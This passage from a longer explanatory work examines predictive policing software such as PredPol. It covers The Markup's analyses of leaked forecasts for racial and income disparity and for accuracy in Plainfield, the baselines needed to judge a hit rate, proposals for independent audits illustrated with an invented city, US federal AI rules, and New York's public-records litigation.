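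## Outside analyses of leaked and released data

Journalists and campaigners worked from files that a company had left exposed online and from records that police agreed to release, because unlike the inspectors general, they had no power to open police databases. The files and records covered dozens of towns that no inspector had visited, but contained little information about what officers did there.

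### Forecasts on an open server

In 2020 Dhruv Mehrotra, then a data journalist at the technology news site Gizmodo, built a search engine for police records and first searched it for "PredPol". The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) reports that the search turned up a few Los Angeles records in a cloud storage folder with no password, and that he then found nearly eight million forecasts for PredPol's customers there by altering the web addresses.

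Gizmodo analysed the files with The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology. This was the first independent study of forecasts that police departments had received. Earlier researchers had either run PredPol's published formula on data they chose themselves or worked for the company.

The files covered 70 jurisdictions, and not all the customers were police. One used the software to forecast oil theft in Venezuela and another to forecast protests in Bahrain. The Markup kept only American city and county forces with at least six months of forecasts. It checked when each force had used the software and, for 20 of them, removed forecasts from outside that period. That left 5.9 million forecasts for 38 jurisdictions between February 2018 and January 2021.

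Recent census figures on race and income were available only for block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents and averaged 28 blocks in these jurisdictions. The reporters assigned every forecast to its block group and ranked the block groups in each jurisdiction by number of forecasts. They then compared the residents of the top 5% and bottom 5% with those of the whole jurisdiction. Because census estimates for small areas are rough, they repeated the analysis at both ends of the margin of error and reported the lowest result.

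The table shows, for each group, the number of jurisdictions (out of 38) where that group made up a larger share of these areas than of the whole jurisdiction.

| Group | Most-targeted areas | Least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

Income followed a similar pattern. Households earning less than $45,000 a year were over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions, while those earning more than $200,000 were over-represented in only 8. According to The Markup, the software made 2,900 forecasts in 29 months for one low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, and 154 for a mostly White area four miles away.

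Across all block groups, the relationship was weaker. The reporters used Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two rankings are unrelated. In the median jurisdiction, the correlation between forecasts and population share was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents, −0.26 for White residents and 0.27 for low-income households. In most jurisdictions, forecasts tended to be more frequent where more Black, Latino or low-income people lived and less frequent where more White people lived, but race and income alone would predict their locations poorly.

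In small towns, the most-targeted 5% of block groups may be a single neighbourhood. Jacksonville, Texas, has 13 block groups, and Plainfield, New Jersey, has 35. In Plainfield's most-targeted areas, 61% of residents were Latino, compared with 31% citywide, and 12% were Black, compared with 34% citywide, according to The Markup's data sheet *Plainfield, N.J.* The least-targeted areas were 52% Black. The pattern therefore holds in Plainfield for Latino residents but is reversed for Black residents.

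A block group is also much larger than a forecast box, so the people near the box may differ from the block group's average. The Markup checked this with block-level figures from the 2010 census, using only 135 block groups whose population had changed little since then. In 66% of them, the most-targeted block had a higher Black or Latino share than the typical block. In one mostly White part of Northridge, in Los Angeles, every forecast fell on a block where almost all the residents were Latino. The block-group analysis had probably understated the disparity, although these 135 were only 2% of the block groups in the study.

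Some errors had the opposite effect. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many forecasts were for car parks at shopping centres and sports fields, and the method attributed them to the affluent White residents nearby. Farmers Branch was one of ten jurisdictions that did not follow the general trend.

### The company's reply

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "incomplete" and "erroneous", but the company agreed that the reports appeared to come from its software. He said the files for at least 20 departments included reports generated for internal testing after those departments had stopped using the product. The reporters had already removed forecasts dated outside each department's period of use. MacDonald also said Jacksonville had set up too many shifts by mistake, which multiplied its forecasts. The reporters kept Jacksonville in the study because its police had received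 those forecasts.

MacDonald's more important argument was that some neighbourhoods received more boxes because their residents reported more crime. The study cannot rule this out, because it compared forecasts with population and did not adjust for crime. It would have found a disparity even if the software had perfectly identified the places where poor residents were being robbed. MacDonald said the company had not adopted the fairness penalty its founders had studied because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

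The Markup replied that some groups report crime less often than others. Federal surveys have repeatedly found that White victims of violence are less likely to go to the police than Black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less. Even a gap this small could contribute to a nineteenfold difference like the one in Elgin, because PredPol listed only the highest-ranked boxes, and a few more or fewer reports could decide whether a block appeared on the map every day or never. Measuring how much of the disparity came from reporting would require a local survey of victims, like the one in Bogotá.

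The leaked files also showed that four forces were using PredPol's software to forecast drug offences, although the company had said in its defence that it used no data on such offences. One of the four, Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 of these forecasts. MacDonald said the company advised new customers to leave out drug crime and other offences that depend on officers' discretion, but let them decide. Piscataway's police chief did not recall any such advice.

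### Missing patrol and stop records

A forecast affects residents only if it changes what officers do. The reporters sent more than 100 records requests to 43 agencies to look for such changes. Most refused. Eleven supplied arrest records, eight supplied records of stops and five supplied reports on the use of force.

The reporters then checked whether each incident had happened on the day of a forecast and within 250 feet of the centre of its box. In the forecast areas, arrests were about as common on days with a forecast as on days without one. Officers may have ignored the forecasts, or they may have visited the boxes and made no extra arrests. To find out which, the reporters needed PredPol's "dosage" records of officers' visits to the boxes, but only two departments provided any. Portage, Michigan, sent two days' worth. Plainfield's records showed so few visits that the reporters doubted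 they were complete.

In all 11 places with arrest data, the most-targeted block groups had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole, and a higher share of Black or Latino residents. The software mostly recommended places where police already made arrests. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would police and software both responding to the same crimes.

In February 2019, Los Angeles police stopped Corey Moses for smoking in a no-smoking area near a train station, where a crime forecast was active at the time. The officer found a warrant for an unpaid fare-evasion fine, and Moses spent the night in jail. Police generally would not comment on whether the software had brought officers to such places. Even a complete file of stops would not show this unless it recorded why the officer was there.

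With both kinds of record, a researcher could compare the same box on days just above and just below the cut-off for the patrol map. If officers spent more time there and stopped more people on the days above the cut-off, the forecast would be the likely cause. The researcher could then check the race of the people stopped and how often the stops uncovered a crime. Without those records, the 2021 study shows who lived where the software recommended patrols, but not what happened to them.

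Police in some places may have made very little use of the forecasts. Only 13 of the 38 agencies replied to the reporters' questions, and 11 of those said they no longer used the software. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they had never shared the forecasts with individual officers.

### Testing the forecasts in Plainfield

Late in the 2021 investigation, Plainfield police officials explained that their sparse patrol records were accurate because the department had bought the software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. This made the records useful for judging the forecasts. When police patrol a predicted area and no crime is reported, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have deterred the crime. In Plainfield, almost no patrols had interfered with the forecasts in this way.

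The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes the test. The software made 23,760 forecasts for the city between 25 February and 18 December 2018, or 80 a day. In 129 cases, officers entered the forecast box during the forecast period, which the department insisted was a coincidence. The reporters excluded those cases and compared the other 23,631 forecasts with police crime reports.

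A forecast counted as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type, in the predicted place, during the predicted shift, which lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes. The reporters enlarged each box from about 500 feet to 600 feet on a side because the software's own boxes varied in size and position and some addresses in the crime reports were vague. The larger boxes made it easier for a forecast to count as correct.

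Fewer than 100 forecasts matched a crime, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, which the software combined, and 0.1% for burglary. The software predicted 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types it forecast, or 10%. Including the 129 visited boxes made no significant difference.

The test could count only crimes that people reported. Plainfield also recorded only the most serious offence in each incident, so a burglary that ended in a killing would appear as a murder, and the reporters would miss a correct burglary forecast. Neither problem seems large enough to turn half a percent into a good score. A more serious limit is that the test covered only one small city. When police in Elgin complained about the software, the company warned that it might not work well in places with little crime.

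The department paid $20,500 for its first year. The Markup quotes Captain David Guarino, who thought the money could have gone to a summer mentoring programme. The company's website carried praise from a Plainfield sergeant who described a robbery ten feet from a forecast location. His account may well be accurate, but with 80 forecasts a day, even a program that is nearly always wrong will produce a few memorable successes.

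### Why a hit rate needs a baseline

The software's success rate was half a percent, but the highest possible rate was also low. The software made 23,631 forecasts, and there were only 336 crimes to find. If each crime had matched one forecast, a perfect program would have scored 1.4%. Overlapping forecasts could raise that figure somewhat, but nowhere near 100%. The hit rate depends heavily on how many forecasts a department asks for, and Plainfield received 80 a day when the most crimes of any kind reported in one day was 22.

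A fairer test is to compare the software with boxes picked at random. Plainfield covers just under six square miles, or about 665 boxes measuring 500 feet on each side, so a random box has about a 0.15% chance of containing any given crime. With the 600-foot boxes used in the test, there are about 460 boxes and the chance is 0.22%.

A correct forecast also has to match the shift. Plainfield had 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults in 297 days, or about 0.22 per shift. A random box in a random shift would be correct about 0.22 ÷ 460, or 0.05%, of the time. The software's rate of 0.6% was roughly twelve times as high. For burglary, the random rate is about 0.04%, and the software's rate was about twice that.

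Criminologists often make this comparison with the predictive accuracy index (PAI), which is the share of crime captured divided by the share of area covered:

PAI = (n / N) / (a / A)

Here n is the number of crimes inside the forecast area, N is the number in the whole city, a is the size of the forecast area and A is the size of the city. Randomly placed boxes score about 1. If a map covers 2% of a city and captures 10% of the city's burglaries, its index is 5.

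The software made about 19 robbery and assault forecasts a day for Plainfield, each in force for 11.25 hours. On average, about nine boxes were therefore in force at any moment, covering 2.0% of the city. The table gives the same calculation for burglary.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts in the test | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes matched | 20 | 8 |
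| Share of crime captured | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| Share of city covered, on average | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Accuracy index | about 7 | about 2 |

The index for robbery and assault is lower than the twelvefold advantage in hit rate because the index counts each of the 20 matched crimes once, while the hit rate counts all 32 overlapping forecasts that matched them. Both calculations assume that crime is equally likely at every hour. But even if every robbery and assault had happened while all of that day's forecasts were active, random boxes would have captured only about six of the 139 crimes.

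The Markup concluded that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". That is about right for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. Randomly placed boxes would have contained about four of the 116 burglaries, and would contain eight or more about one time in twenty.

Random boxes are a weak baseline, though, because crime clusters. In Seattle, half of all reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. If the blocks were of equal size, a map of them would have an index of 11. That map relies on hindsight and covers every type of crime, so it isn't a fair comparison for a daily forecast, but knowing a city's usual trouble spots could clearly produce an index of 7. Elgin's police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

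It is therefore more useful to compare the forecasts with a simple map of past crime that covers the same area. The Los Angeles inspectors could also have run this test. When two maps cover the same area, the ratio of their indexes equals the ratio of the crime they capture. In the Los Angeles trial, the algorithm captured 1.9 times as much crime as the analysts did. The Markup released the forecasts, the crime data and its code, so a researcher could make the comparison for Plainfield.

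Comparing maps of equal area matters because the index tends to favour small maps. A program that captures 10% of crime in 1% of a city scores 10, while one that captures 30% in 5% scores 6, although its patrols would be near three times as many crimes.

A forecast can have a good index and still not be worth acting on. In Plainfield, about 994 of every 1,000 boxes forecast for robbery or assault had no such crime during the shift. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed an early paper by the company's founders, told The Markup that predicting crime where it does not occur is "destructive", because sending police somewhere can itself cause harm. Ferguson objected that forecasts lasting more than 11 hours hardly put officers in the right place at the right time, as the software was supposed to do.

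### Amnesty's investigation in Britain

While the American studies followed one company's product, *Automated Racism*, a report published by the human rights group Amnesty International UK in February 2025, looked at police forces across the UK. It found that almost three-quarters of them were using technology to try to predict crime. Computer Weekly's *UK police forces 'supercharging racism' with predictive policing* explains that such systems may assess particular people or places. Amnesty also produced an online map where residents can check whether their local force uses a tool and which one. The map is a gain in openness, given that advocates in at least six American cities had not known that their police used PredPol.

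Amnesty argued that the tools use historically biased data to direct yet more policing at poor and racialised communities, and that this breaches Britain's human rights obligations. It called for the tools to be banned. In Amnesty International UK's announcement of the report, Sacha Deshmukh said the systems "serve only to supercharge racism".

Richardson and colleagues made the same argument about data in relation to American forces. Its strength again depends on the records each tool uses, which a count of forces does not show. The announcement also says that these forces try to predict crime "by racially profiling communities", but a count of tools is not enough to support that claim.

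A police force can own a forecasting tool without acting on it. Plainfield would have counted as a user in 2018, when its officers were ignoring 80 forecasts a day. Researchers would need to match each British force's forecasts with its patrol logs and stop-and-search records, by place and date, to find out which forces changed their patrols because of a forecast and whom officers then stopped.

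## What a required independent audit would involve

The official reviews in Los Angeles and Chicago began years after police started using the software, and the journalists who studied PredPol could get almost no patrol records. Since 2018, researchers and campaigners have proposed routine independent audits, in which someone who neither sells nor operates a tool examines it and how it is used. Under most of these proposals, police could use the software only if they allowed an audit.

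### Assessment before purchase

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a detailed plan in 2018. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, took environmental law as their model. American federal agencies have to study how a project such as a highway would affect its surroundings before they go ahead. Under the AI Now plan, a police department would do something similar before committing itself to a forecasting tool:

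1. The department publishes its definition of an "automated decision system".
2. It discloses each system it has or wants, with the purpose, reach, rules for use and timetable.
3. It assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and plans how to deal with them.
4. It explains how outside researchers will get access once the system is running, for example within six months.
5. The public comments, and people who find the assessment inadequate can take their case to an oversight body or a court.
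6. The department renews the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

How an audit requirement defines the tools it covers determines which ones are audited. European data protection law defines profiling as the evaluation of a person, so a definition copied from it could miss a tool that ranks places. Reisman and colleagues suggest wording that includes any tool that tries to predict crime trends and recommends where to send police. They would also cover donated tools. Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council.

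The plan's main weakness is that the department writes the assessment, and a department that wants the software has a reason to find it acceptable. Environmental assessments have had the same problem. In Corpus Christi, Texas, officials failed to anticipate that a highway would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and residents later reached a multi-million-dollar settlement. Reisman and colleagues warn that without oversight, agencies could treat assessments as a formality. Canada already requires its federal agencies to complete a checklist-style version, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*.

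### A regulator for police software

Several speakers at a 2024 workshop wanted someone outside the police to judge predictive technologies. In the closing panel, recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Andrea Headley proposed that an independent body weigh a technology's costs and benefits before police deploy it widely. Jens Ludwig of the University of Chicago and the criminologist David Weisburd wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The law professor Elizabeth Joh pointed out that police technology, like a drug, can do serious harm, yet nobody has to weigh its costs and benefits before police start using it.

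The comparison with medicines has limits. A pill has the same ingredients everywhere, but a forecasting tool learns from local records, and its effects depend on what officers do in the areas it flags. Approval based on results in Los Angeles would therefore be weak evidence that the tool works in a small town. A national body could, however, have many cities run the same trial and combine the results. That could solve the problem with the Philadelphia experiment, which was too small to detect even large effects.

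The British law reform charity JUSTICE has made a similar proposal. England and Wales have 43 police forces, and each chooses its own technology. *New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing* (JUSTICE, 2025) calls for an independent central body that would set mandatory standards in statutory codes, as the Forensic Science Regulator does for forensic science, and help forces test tools against them. The body would include a citizens' panel. According to The Justice Gap's *Charity urges reform to curb police 'AI wild west'*, it would enforce the standards through a "Kitemark", a British certification mark. WiredGov reported that a parliamentary committee had already recommended such a mark for police technology.

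JUSTICE supports its case with the example of a gunshot detector with a claimed accuracy of 97%, which an independent review put at 14%. Figures that far apart may measure different things, so the new body would have to define accuracy before certifying anything. Missing features are easier to spot. After Utah signed a $20.7 million contract for a crime-detection system called Banjo, auditors found that it lacked the AI capabilities its vendor had advertised.

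The civil liberties group Liberty wants compulsory independent testing before police use any AI system, followed by continuous monitoring. Its petition, *Demand Limits on Police AI*, also calls for a regulator to enforce the rules and a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. In *Police use of AI*, Cardoso (2026) argues on Liberty's behalf that voluntary oversight is failing. In Bristol, the council and police fed data on more than 90% of the population into a database used to build risk-scoring models. They quietly closed two models after years of use, when the scores proved "inaccurate" and "not fit for operational use". A test on past data might have revealed this before anyone relied on the scores.

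In June 2026 the police launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million of government funding over three years. According to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time*, it will identify, test and roll out tools for all 43 forces. Its tests may be valuable, but they are not independent audits, because the centre's job is to spread AI through the police. Cardoso wants the centre to have regulatory power and the government to fund new tools only if forces can show that the tools are effective, safe and compatible with people's rights.

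British law does not yet require this much. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that police forces must either rigorously test and monitor an opaque system, with strong human review, or not use it (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). But police use of AI in England and Wales has no specific legal basis, according to Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*. The government has promised a "single, expert regulatory body" in its Police Reform Bill, though Computer Weekly describes the body as part of a framework for facial recognition.

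### Choosing the auditor

A vendor that hires its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. This is a serious objection to mandatory audits, since much of the early evidence for PredPol and Operation LASER came from people with a stake in them. Reisman and colleagues warn that relying on volunteers instead would put an "unfunded tax" on researchers and the communities they work with. They suggest paying auditors with public money and having an independent oversight body, such as an inspector general's office, support the work.

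A city could also charge every vendor a fixed fee and let its inspector general choose the auditor. The vendor would then help pay for the audit without controlling who did it.

### Opening the records and the software

To judge both a place-based tool and its use, the auditor needs:

- the crime records that the tool learns from, with a mark on each incident that officers discovered themselves
- every forecast, including any that officers did not receive
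- patrol logs and vehicle locations
- records of stops, searches and arrests, with the time, place and outcome
- the tool itself, or a way to run it on records that the auditor chooses

Vendors may object that this would expose trade secrets, but Reisman and colleagues argue that an auditor can examine many systems using only the inputs, the outputs and simple information about the algorithm. At a minimum, they want vendors to waive secrecy over testing, validation and unequal effects on different groups. In a December 2024 report on AI in criminal justice, the Department of Justice went further and recommended outside audits of source code. Running a tool shows how it treats the auditor's records, while reading the code may also reveal an undisclosed input or an error that those records did not trigger.

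The Justice Department describes a precedent in software that analyses mixed DNA samples. In the 2010s, scientific advisers to the president worried that most studies validating the software involved its vendors, and legal scholars objected to its secrecy. Laboratories then ran joint studies, and vendors gave opposing lawyers better access to their source code. In 2021, a draft federal review still found gaps in the validation, but the vendors had shown that they could open their code to critics and stay in business.

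A police department should write the auditor's access into its contract with the vendor, because it has the most leverage before it signs. In August 2019, Chicago's police had no copy of their own model, so they could not have given one to an auditor.

### Testing an invented tool

Suppose a city divided into 2,000 boxes buys a tool that marks 20 of them, or 1% of the city, for burglary and car crime each day. Residents report 3,000 of these crimes a year, and the licence costs $60,000 a year. These figures are invented.

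The auditor first tests the tool's accuracy. The Justice Department recommends using records from before deployment, because patrols guided by the tool have not yet changed where crime happens. The auditor therefore runs the tool to forecast each day of the year before launch, using only earlier records. The tool's boxes contain 240 of that year's 3,000 crimes, or 8%. A simple map of the 20 boxes with the most crime in the previous year contains 210, or 7%, and random boxes would contain about 30.

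Both methods capture the same 150 crimes, the tool alone captures another 90, and the map alone captures another 60. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 1.4% of the time, so the tool is probably better than the map. But if patrols prevent a quarter of the crimes in the boxes, the tool prevents only seven or eight more crimes a year than the map would, at a cost of about $8,000 each. A gain this small would not be surprising, since the Justice Department notes that simple and sophisticated models could be similarly accurate in a 2016 federal forecasting contest using data from Portland, Oregon.

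Once the tool has been running for some months, the auditor can test for a feedback loop by running it twice for the same period, once with all the records and once without the incidents that officers discovered while patrolling its boxes. If 18 of the 20 daily boxes stay the same, feedback is having little effect. If only nine do, past patrols largely determine where officers are sent next, and the department should filter out those incidents, as the Justice Department suggests.

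The disparity test depends heavily on what the auditor compares the forecasts with. Suppose the city's poorer east side gets half of the boxes.

| Measure | East side's share |
|---|---|
| Forecast boxes | 50% |
| Residents | 30% |
| Reported burglaries and car crimes | 45% |
| Estimated total, including unreported crimes | 35% |

The last row uses a survey in which victims reported 60% of these crimes on the east side and 40% elsewhere. The east side gets far too many boxes compared with its population, but only slightly too many compared with reported crime. No distribution of boxes can match both population and reported crime. Critics of mandatory audits can fairly object that experts have not agreed on a measure of fairness, and Reisman and colleagues acknowledge that governments have no agreed method for ensuring it. The auditor can publish all the comparisons, but elected officials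 should choose the measure and the largest acceptable gap before they see the results, so that neither the police nor their critics can choose the figure that suits them.

The auditor needs a short experiment to measure the tool's effect on stops. Suppose the tool lists 40 boxes a day for 180 days, and a random draw decides which 20 go to officers each day and which 20 are withheld. Officers patrol as many boxes as before. They make 270 stops in the boxes they receive and 180 in the withheld ones. The gap of 90 is more than four times the typical random variation, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

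Officers find a weapon, drugs or stolen goods in 30 of their stops in the boxes they receive and 27 of their stops in the withheld boxes. The forecasts therefore led to about 90 extra stops and three extra finds. Even allowing for chance, the true number of extra finds is probably below 20. The auditor would also break the stops down by race and other characteristics, and check complaints and uses of force, as the Justice Department recommends.

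The same experiment is much less informative about crime. If the withheld boxes had 100 of the target crimes and patrols prevented a quarter of the crimes in the other boxes, the audit would have slightly less than an even chance of a statistically significant result. A city could therefore learn that forecasts increase stops well before it learned whether they reduce crime. Pooling results from many cities would help shorten that delay.

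### Publishing the results and acting on them

Reisman and colleagues want agencies to publish enough detail for outside experts to check an assessment, along with a plain summary for everyone else. They also want a public log of the researchers given access, and want those researchers' findings published openly, after a delay if necessary. In the invented city, the auditor could hold back recent box locations so that burglars could not use them, and keep the vendor's code confidential, but neither restriction would justify withholding the test results.

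Audits may change little if the police are free to ignore them. Chicago's police department did not address several of its inspector general's recommendations. Audits would be harder to ignore if rules fixed the consequences in advance. For example, the invented city's council could have required the city to cancel the contract and use the simple map unless the tool captured at least a fifth more crime than the map. The tool would have failed, because it captured only a seventh more.

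This would save $60,000 a year, but it might not reduce the stops, because officers could behave the same way in the map's boxes. To fix that, the department would have to give officers clear rules on what to do there, as Pittsburgh's did.

The city would also need a new audit after any major change to the software, because the earlier findings could be out of date, as those of RAND's evaluation in Chicago were.

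### Federal rules and their reach

The US government's own AI is subject to binding rules. In 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum that set minimum practices for AI affecting people's rights or safety. OMB replaced it on 3 April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

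The 2025 rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights or safety. The rules presume that crime forecasting by law enforcement is high-impact. Before using such a tool, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that compares its expected benefits with those of existing methods. The agency must then monitor the tool, train its operators and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal. It must stop using a tool that does not comply.

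Agencies had a year to document their compliance. The rules were still in force in April 2026, when OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) directed agencies to report their AI uses and any waivers. The rules matter for forecasting because the Justice Department's list of AI uses, which grew by 31% in a year, includes crime prediction, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*.

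The 2025 rules do not require an independent audit. Someone at the same agency who did not work on the tool's development reviews the impact assessment. An agency without access to the software may send test data to the vendor and accept the results the vendor returns. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", although the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver.

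These rules do not apply to city police, because the memorandum covers only federal agencies' own use of AI. The government of the District of Columbia is also exempt. The Justice Department's 2024 report makes nonbinding recommendations for local police, including an impact assessment before use, outside audits, and contracts that require regular evaluation. The report repeatedly cites the 2024 memorandum as a model, but the White House replaced that memorandum four months after the report came out.

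The federal government has more influence over local police through grants. The Justice Department recommended making federal money for facial recognition conditional on testing, and at the 2024 workshop Andrew Ferguson suggested similar conditions for predictive policing. Such conditions would not cover software that a vendor gives away, as one did in New Orleans. They also need enforcement. Chicago's police, for example, never carried out the evaluation that their federal grant extension required. The government could withhold part of the money until the grantee publishes its audit.

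### Cost and legitimacy

A full audit would probably cost a small department such as Plainfield's more than the software itself. Weisburd noted at the workshop that some small agencies lack the resources or knowledge to question vendors properly. These agencies could share some of the work. If a code review cost $120,000 and a vendor had 60 customers, each would pay $2,000. The Justice Department accepts shared testing for facial recognition if the tests represent how each agency uses the technology.

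A shared audit would not cover the effect on local stops, and a small town might have too few crimes for a useful local test of accuracy. A department that can't afford an audit could use a simple map of past crime instead. Philip Lukens, a former police chief, said that validation requirements should be weighed against the urgency of public safety. Using the map while waiting for an audit would help address this concern. Patrols based on the map would still need monitoring, but there would be no secret software to examine.

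Some campaigners reject audits because they want predictive policing to end. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition opposes oversight as a goal, and The Justice Gap reports that Liberty has also called for an end to this kind of policing. An audit can make the practice look acceptable by reducing a dispute about police power to a question about software performance. A certification mark carries the greatest risk, because a force could point to it while using the tool in ways nobody had tested.

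This objection is strongest when an audit can lead only to recommendations, and weaker when police must stop using a tool that fails, as Liberty's petition demands. Reisman and colleagues also intended their assessments to help people decide whether a system is acceptable at all. But residents might still not want police to use a tool that passed every test in the invented city, and auditors have no authority to overrule them.

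## Disclosure laws and public records cases

People can audit a forecasting tool or object to it only if they know the police have it. Residents have mostly found out from journalists, leaked files, purchase records and freedom of information requests. Amnesty also used such requests in Britain. Some governments have since tried to make disclosure routine.

Disclosure can cover a tool's existence, the data it learns from, how it turns that data into forecasts, the forecasts themselves, and what police did with them. A department can be open about one of these and secretive about the rest. In New York City, campaigners and council members tried to get this information through a lawsuit, a task force and a disclosure law.

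### The Brennan Center's lawsuit

On 14 June 2016 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, used the state's Freedom of Information Law to ask the New York Police Department (NYPD) for its records on predictive policing. Its nine requests covered purchases, vendors' emails, rules for use, contacts with federal agencies, input data, algorithms and their output, past uses, audits, and nondisclosure agreements. Two weeks later the NYPD refused all nine, saying that the records "would reveal non-routine techniques and procedures". When it rejected an appeal in August, it added that the records contained trade secrets and internal opinions, and that releasing them would endanger the department's computer systems.

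The Brennan Center sued the New York Police Department in December 2016. It said purchase orders showed that the city had paid Palantir, which sold a forecasting feature, more than $2.5 million since 2012. The police replied in April 2017 that they did not use Palantir for forecasting and had built their own system. According to the Brennan Center's *NYPD Predictive Policing Timeline* (2021), they had used that system since 2013, but they did not publish a paper describing it until January 2017.

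In court, the police argued that publishing the results of a trial of three vendors' products would hurt those companies and discourage others from offering theirs. They also defended the secrecy of their own system, saying that anyone with its code or weights could use public databases to make the same forecasts. They argued that offenders could then work out where officers would be, which would put the officers at risk.

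In *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept* (2017), decided on 22 December, the police had to give specific reasons for withholding each kind of record because New York law presumes that government records are public. Courts decide whether something is a trade secret by considering how widely it is known, how well its owner guards it, its value to competitors, and how hard it was to develop or would be to copy. The only fact the police official who gave evidence offered on these points was that the vendors had signed nondisclosure agreements. Judge Barbara Jaffe held that the agreements did not prove that disclosure would cause substantial harm, and called the fear of losing future vendors "fatally speculative".

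A department's promise of confidentiality therefore isn't enough to make a sales email a trade secret. But this was a trial court's decision, and it rested on the weakness of the police evidence. A vendor that could document what its method cost to develop and how valuable it would be to rivals might still win.

The table compares the ruling with what the police had released when they finished in April 2019.

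| Record | Ruling in December 2017 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Emails with vendors | Release, removing only social security and phone numbers | Released |
| Past forecasts | Release those more than six months old | Some maps and data released, but most forecasts no longer existed |
| Notes by the official who developed the system | Release | Released |
| Summary of the vendors' trial | Judge to read it privately first | Released |
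| Crime data the system used | Refused | Not released |
| Algorithm and code | No ruling | The institute had withdrawn its request |

Jaffe refused the request for the input data because the Brennan Center had first made it in its final written reply, which gave the police no proper chance to respond. The Brennan Center (2018) filed a new request that July, but *Predictive Policing Explained* (Brennan Center, 2020) reports that the department had still not disclosed the data by April 2020. The court never decided whether the police could keep the code secret to stop offenders copying the forecasts, because the Brennan Center had dropped its request for the code.

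### Forecasts that nobody saved

The police released about 2,600 pages nearly three years after the original request. Much of this concerned the 2016 trial of PredPol, Azavea and a smaller company, KeyStats. Each vendor had to pick five boxes, 300 feet on a side, for every precinct, shift and type of crime. With three shifts and six crime types, that came to 90 boxes a day in each precinct. PredPol complained that the police's fixed grid forced it to forecast crime in boxes with almost no chance of one, and withdrew in May.

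The documents also show that Azavea had asked for the locations of mental health facilities and methadone clinics, among many other places. Residents might well object to police treating a clinic as a sign of likely crime, but they could not do so while the list of inputs was secret.

The department said its own system used shootings, emergency calls about gunfire, and complaints about seven major crimes, but not arrests. Excluding arrests would limit any feedback loop, but outsiders could not check the department's claim without the data.

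In April 2019 a New York police records official swore that the department's system did not "store, maintain, or recreate past output predictions". According to the Brennan Center, it also kept no log of who made or viewed a forecast. A right to see records is of little use if the department does not have to keep them, and without these records nobody could repeat The Markup's Plainfield test in New York.

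The institute also received no audits. The Intercept's *Transparency Advocates Win Release of NYPD "Predictive Policing" Documents* (2018) reports that the only rules the police produced were privacy guidelines for the Domain Awareness System, a city-wide network of cameras and sensors. The guidelines dated from 2009, four years before the forecasting began.

### A task force without examples

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the city council's technology committee, proposed a much broader law. It would have required city agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they used for policing, penalties or targeting services, and to let the public test the systems. City officials objected that this would create security risks and help people "game" the systems.

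*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) describes how a later draft replaced the code requirement with a public list of systems and their purposes. For each system, the city would have had to say how it would release technical information or explain why it could not. The final version dropped all these disclosure duties and only set up a task force to make recommendations. The council passed it 47 to 0 in December 2017.

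The task force first met in 2018 and had no power to demand information. The law also exempted anything that would interfere with police operations or reveal proprietary information, grounds close to those the NYPD was using against the Brennan Center. In April 2019 two members told the council that the city, citing privacy and security, had not identified a single automated system to them despite repeated requests (Stoyanovich and Barocas, 2019, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*). Members had designed a short form for agencies to describe each system, but the city made them abandon it for reasons the two said were unclear.

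In its official report, New York City attributes part of the difficulty to the law's definition of an automated decision system. The definition covered any computerised algorithm that helped an agency make decisions, which arguably included spreadsheets and internet searches. This made a complete inventory difficult, but it hardly explains why members could not see one obvious example, the police forecasting system. The police finished releasing thousands of pages about that system to the Brennan Center in the same month that the two members testified.

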